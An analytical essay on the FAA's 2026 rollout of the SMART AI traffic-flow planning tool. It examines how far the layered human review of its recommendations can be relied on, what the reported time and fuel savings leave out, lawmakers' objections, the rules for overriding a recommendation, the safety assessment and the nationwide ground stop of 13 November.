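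The conflicts that the FAA says SMART identifies seem to be mainly scheduling clashes, not pairs of aircraft flying too close together. For example, an airport might be able to land 40 aircraft an hour but have 52 due between five and six o'clock. If planners notice at noon, they can move a few departures earlier or later, but if they don't notice until five, most of the 52 will already be in the air and some will have to circle.

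On 22 June 2026, the FAA awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence, a company whose software airlines already use. Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that three firms had competed. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years and also covers Flow Management Data and Services, a larger system that includes SMART as an enhancement. The larger system will become the core technical system of the FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which balances air traffic demand with capacity across the country.

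### From Washington to all 22 centres

The FAA began using SMART "in a limited mode" on 21 September (Wilkinson, 2026, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*), starting with the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the government would "slow roll" the tool, with gradual improvement by the following summer. *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) gives 2028 as the expected date for full national use.

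Officials described the first uses differently. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports a plan to begin by rescheduling flights cancelled by bad weather, and only later to coordinate routes and schedules before departure. But at the launch, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said staff were already making "subtle trajectory changes" and advising the Command Center on weather. An evaluator would need to know which of these tasks the Washington trial covered, because rescheduling cancelled flights provides little evidence about the quality of reroutes.

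On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which control aircraft travelling between airports.

### Who can refuse a recommendation

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center, which forwards them to individual air traffic facilities. Local managers there decide whether to carry them out. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

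| Who | What they can refuse | What they can see | What the FAA's public account leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in Washington | Passing a recommendation on | SMART's combined data and forecasts | How many suggestions they discard, and why |
| Command Center staff | Probably sending it to facilities | Traffic and restrictions across the country | Whether they check each recommendation again or mainly relay it |
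| Local facility managers | Carrying it out | Their own staffing, equipment and traffic | Whether they see SMART's forecast or only the recommendation, and how long they have to answer |
| Controllers | Any step that would bring aircraft too close together | Radar and radio | Whether they can set aside an accepted plan for other reasons |

On this account, SMART uses management by consent, since nothing happens until a local manager approves. This holds only if a recommendation lapses when the manager doesn't answer, for example because they are busy with a radar fault. If the Command Center instead takes silence to mean no objection, SMART uses management by exception at that facility.

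It is also unclear whether SMART or a specialist writes the recommendations. The Department of Transportation says both that the platform produces them and that specialists use the platform to make them. If SMART generates a reroute, the specialist is the first person to check it. If the specialist proposes the reroute after looking at SMART's display, someone else checks it first, and the specialist may be inclined to defend it.

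### Whether the checks are independent

A recommendation that passes three sets of reviewers sounds safe. If each would miss one bad recommendation in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But if the second and third reviewers lean heavily on the one before, the formula for high dependence used earlier gives each of them a 55% chance of missing what the previous reviewer missed:

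0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.03

About one bad recommendation in 33 would then get through, 30 times as many.

The FAA's arrangement could produce either result. Suppose SMART's weather feed has stopped updating, the display still shows a gap between two storms, and the specialist recommends sending flights through it. Command Center staff who look at the same display will see the same gap. A local manager who receives the recommendation from the national centre may reasonably assume that two sets of experts have checked the weather, and check only whether enough controllers are on duty.

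Local managers are the most promising check because they can have information that SMART lacks. A manager may know that a controller has just gone home ill, or that pilots are refusing to fly through a gap in the weather that SMART treats as open. This helps only if the manager has time to question the recommendation and knows its assumptions. A line reading "assumes gap stays open until 16:30, weather data from 14:10" would show the manager what to check.

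Controllers use radar and radio, so they have evidence about where aircraft are that doesn't depend on SMART. But they are checking that aircraft are far enough apart, and a poor reroute can keep each pair safely separated while giving one controller too many pairs to watch.

Airlines could provide another check, since their dispatchers plan routes and fuel and can object to a reroute before departure. This check may not be fully independent, because Air Space Intelligence already supplies major airlines, and an airline may be checking the FAA's recommendation with software from the same company. An assessor would have to compare the two products' models and data feeds to find out whether this matters.

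### The FAA's case

The FAA calls SMART a planning layer that works alongside its existing traffic systems. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that the agency says the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. SMART therefore can't clear an aircraft to climb or turn it towards another, and controllers would still have their radar and radios if it failed.

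Officials have consistently stressed human control. Duffy said at the launch that a human would always manage American airspace, and later called SMART essentially "dumb AI". The Department of Transportation says SMART does not actively manage planes in the sky. Its scheduling recommendations go to operations experts, who consider whether to pass them along.

The FAA also argues that earlier planning helps controllers, who don't have to deal with a traffic peak in the air if planners spread it out before departure. Bedford expects less congestion and a lighter workload for controllers, and says better tools will lead to much better decisions. The agency began in one region and said it would add functions as it tested the platform, trained staff and assessed the results.

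This argument is strong against the fear that software will steer aircraft, but weaker on whether SMART can affect safety at all. Wilkinson reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, but a tool for reducing delays can still change how many aircraft a controller has to handle. For example, suppose SMART forecasts 33 aircraft an hour in a sector that can handle 40, and managers accept a reroute that adds five, for an expected total of 38. If the forecast was four too low, 42 arrive, two more than the controller can handle, even though people passed on the recommendation and no data went directly from SMART to the control system.

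Working without SMART also carries risk, because planners would have to use their older forecasts, which might have been eight aircraft too low. The FAA could answer much of the criticism by publishing how often sectors exceeded their planned load with and without SMART's recommendations.

### What the reported savings leave out

Ryan reports that on 10 November the FAA credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, and said this saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The total saving is 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. The 180 reroutes average fewer than four a day over the first 50 days.

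The figures don't include the number of recommendations. If specialists made 200 and managers accepted 180, people refused one in ten, and an evaluator would want to know whether managers were checking properly. If SMART produced 2,000 and managers accepted 180, people refused more than nine in ten, and an evaluator would want to know whether the software was wasting managers' time. One recommendation might also cover 20 flights avoiding the same storm, so 180 reroutes could come from nine decisions.

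An average time saving can hide losses on individual flights. If 120 flights each saved 20 minutes and 60 each lost 10, the average would be a saving of 10 minutes. The average also leaves out delays to other flights. A reroute that saves one aircraft 10 minutes by using a busy route might delay three others by five minutes each.

The saving also depends on an estimate of how long the original route would have taken. If that estimate comes from SMART's own forecast, the saving is only as reliable as the forecast. A better comparison would use similar flights on similar days without SMART, or at least an estimate from a separate model.

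The figures are also no evidence of safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a dangerous situation, and each was an independent test, they would support only a claim that fewer than about one in 60 reroutes is dangerous. Because the reroutes came from just nine decisions, the evidence would be much weaker. To assess safety, the FAA would need records of overloaded sectors, late route changes and controllers' reports of extra work, for refused recommendations as well as accepted ones.

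### Objections from lawmakers, airlines and others

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART until the agency explained its testing, rollout and evaluation. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports (Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Several sources had told them that frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. They also objected to starting the rollout around Washington, one of the country's busiest areas of airspace, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025.

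The lawmakers also warned about automation bias among overworked staff. Research gives good support for that concern but doesn't show that SMART's users are accepting bad advice. The lawmakers asked how accurate the AI models are in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages, when average accuracy on ordinary days is least informative. They also asked whether the Transportation Department classifies SMART as high-impact under memorandum M-25-21, and requested the documents that would follow from either answer.

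One signatory, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, had already discussed the tool with Bedford. A week before the letter, Beyer said "a good conversation" had eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026), but he evidently still wanted the evidence in writing.

On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. According to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026), they feared that it might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually refers to language models making up facts. The FAA describes SMART as predictive, and the lawmakers asked in their letter which models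 it uses. If SMART has no language model, a more likely danger is a forecast that is badly wrong but looks plausible.

Airlines' views seem to have changed between the contract and the launch. In June, Chris Sununu, who heads the trade group Airlines for America, called SMART an encouraging step and said airlines were working closely with the FAA. By 18 September, airlines still could not get answers to basic questions, including whether they could opt out, according to a Politico investigation described in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026). An airline that supports better planning may still want to be able to decline a reroute when its own dispatcher has noticed a mistake. But if every airline can decline, SMART will be less able to spread out a peak.

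In their October letter, the lawmakers asked what the FAA had learned from consulting the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, and whether the agency had met its obligations to notify employees' representatives and bargain with them. The union's own opinion of SMART isn't clear from these questions. The questions matter for safety because controllers could have identified, before the launch, cases where a recommendation would reach them too late to refuse.

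Other critics say SMART won't solve the bigger problems with air traffic control, according to *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). That is an argument about how to spend money, and it could be right even if SMART works perfectly.

### Overriding a recommendation after acceptance

The lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic management specialists can manually override a recommendation after local leadership has accepted it. This is probably their most important question about overrides, because forecasts change between acceptance and flight.

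For example, a manager might accept a reroute at 2:00 that sends one flight every five minutes through a gap in a line of storms, starting at 3:30. At 3:50, a specialist sees that the gap is closing. If the specialist can cancel the reroute immediately, few aircraft are affected. If the specialist has to find the manager, who then has to call the Command Center, cancelling might take 20 minutes, and four more flights would set off towards the storm. Controllers can turn those flights away safely, but only one at a time and in airspace the storm has shrunk.

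Public descriptions differ on who may reject a recommendation. Ryan reports that local management decides whether to implement it. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes The New York Times as saying that controllers can "choose to heed or ignore" the recommendations. Both could be true if managers choose the plan and controllers may depart from it. A controller's responsibility for separation clearly covers turning an aircraft to avoid another, but it is unclear whether it also covers dropping the reroute for the next dozen flights because the sector is getting too busy.

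If every controller had that freedom, one could abandon a reroute while the next sector's controller still expected it, and aircraft would arrive where that second controller wasn't expecting them. A workable rule might let any controller immediately stop new flights from joining a reroute, with the local supervisor then deciding what to do about those already on it. The FAA should also specify who tells the Command Center and how quickly.

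The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations compared with other information. Without guidance, one facility may treat a recommendation as a suggestion and another as an instruction from headquarters.

### Keeping a record of refusals

The October letter also asks how the FAA documents overrides and whether it records them in the National Traffic Management Log, which is used to record traffic restrictions and similar measures.

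Suppose SMART suggests 400 reroutes. The specialists drop 150, the Command Center drops 50, and local managers refuse 20, leaving 180. A log that starts when the Command Center contacts the facilities will contain 200 recommendations and 20 refusals, an acceptance rate of 90%. The rate for all 400 suggestions is 45%. Most of the checking happens in Washington before the log starts, so the 90% figure might wrongly suggest that people approve nearly everything.

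A useful record would therefore track each recommendation from the specialists' review through every later decision, including any cancellation. Reviewers could then see whether local managers catch mistakes that the specialists miss. If managers refuse only recommendations with an obvious staffing problem, and never ones with a faulty weather forecast, that would suggest they rely on the earlier checks for everything else.

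### The signed safety assessment

The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had carried out a safety risk management evaluation of SMART and had completed and signed the document recording it, and they requested a copy. They also asked whether anyone had waived or shortened a review step to meet the 21 September launch, and whether the FAA's air traffic organisation or the department's political leadership had set the date.

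A signature would identify who had accepted the remaining risk and on what evidence, though it would not prove that SMART is safe. The FAA's safety manual has separate sections on who may approve safety requirements and who may accept risk. If the signed document covers the whole chain of human checks, it should describe what happens when a specialist or manager misses a bad recommendation. That analysis still has to be done if the document covers only the software.

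The FAA might have decided that SMART needs only a light assessment because controllers keep aircraft apart. That would be reasonable for a display that no one uses to change traffic. It is harder to defend for recommendations that have already changed the routes of 180 flights, because the FAA would be assuming that the human checks are effective instead of testing them.

The manual also addresses local implementation of national changes separately. An assessment for Washington wouldn't necessarily cover a centre with different weather, staffing and traffic. The FAA would have to show either that these differences don't matter or that each centre has dealt with them.

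### Expansion on day 50

The lawmakers understood that the Washington launch would begin a 90-day evaluation before wider deployment. An evaluation of that length starting on 21 September would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the national expansion on 10 November, after 50 days.

An early expansion could be reasonable. The FAA may have planned to keep evaluating SMART while more centres used it, and the lawmakers were describing the plan as they understood it. The expansion may also have given the other centres only a few functions, leaving full implementation for 2028. The FAA could also justify expanding early if it had set clear targets and met them ahead of schedule.

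The lawmakers had asked the FAA what data it would track, what results would count as success, who would judge them, and what benchmarks would determine whether to continue. Ryan reports that the 10 November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. The only results it gave were savings in time and fuel, which can't show whether people caught SMART's mistakes.

The trial also took place in one region during early autumn, so it could have provided little evidence about days when storms affect several centres at once and all of them need the Command Center's attention. Now that 22 centres use SMART, a mistake in a shared forecast can reach managers across the country at the same time.

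### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the announcement, the FAA stopped flights from taking off nationwide. A technical problem had begun at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and the agency issued the stop "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The stop lasted nearly five hours. Airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

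*FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA found SMART had played no part in the stop and blamed ageing equipment. The agency attributed the stop to a flood of data from two sites, according to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* gives a compatible account from sources, who said that an update to the network connecting the control system had caused a reboot, a crash and an outage.

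The FAA was investigating its own systems, but its explanation is plausible. If SMART sends nothing directly to the control system, it has no obvious way to flood that system's network, and the timing alone is weak evidence that SMART caused the outage. The finding is not evidence about the quality of SMART's recommendations, which no one had blamed.

The outage does show why SMART needs a tested fallback mode. A network failure could cut off some of SMART's 200 data streams and the telephone or data links that managers would use to question a recommendation. A smaller failure had occurred on SMART's launch day, when a construction crew in New Jersey cut a fibre line and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. Bedford said that day that the existing network had only one backup after such a cut, and that cloud services would offer more routes for data. More routes would help keep SMART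 running, but planners would still need a way to recognise forecasts based on incomplete data.

### The second letter to the FAA

On 24 November, 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They wrote that they had not received any substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART before extending it. "Largely untested" may be too strong, because the FAA could have tests that it hasn't shared, but Congress and the public can't rely on evidence they haven't seen.

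The lawmakers asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what backups would keep air traffic control working if the tool failed. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. If the reports are true, local managers may hesitate to override a recommendation from headquarters.

The lawmakers wanted answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to them directly. A private reply might satisfy Congress, but controllers and airlines would still need to know who can cancel a reroute once a local manager has accepted it.
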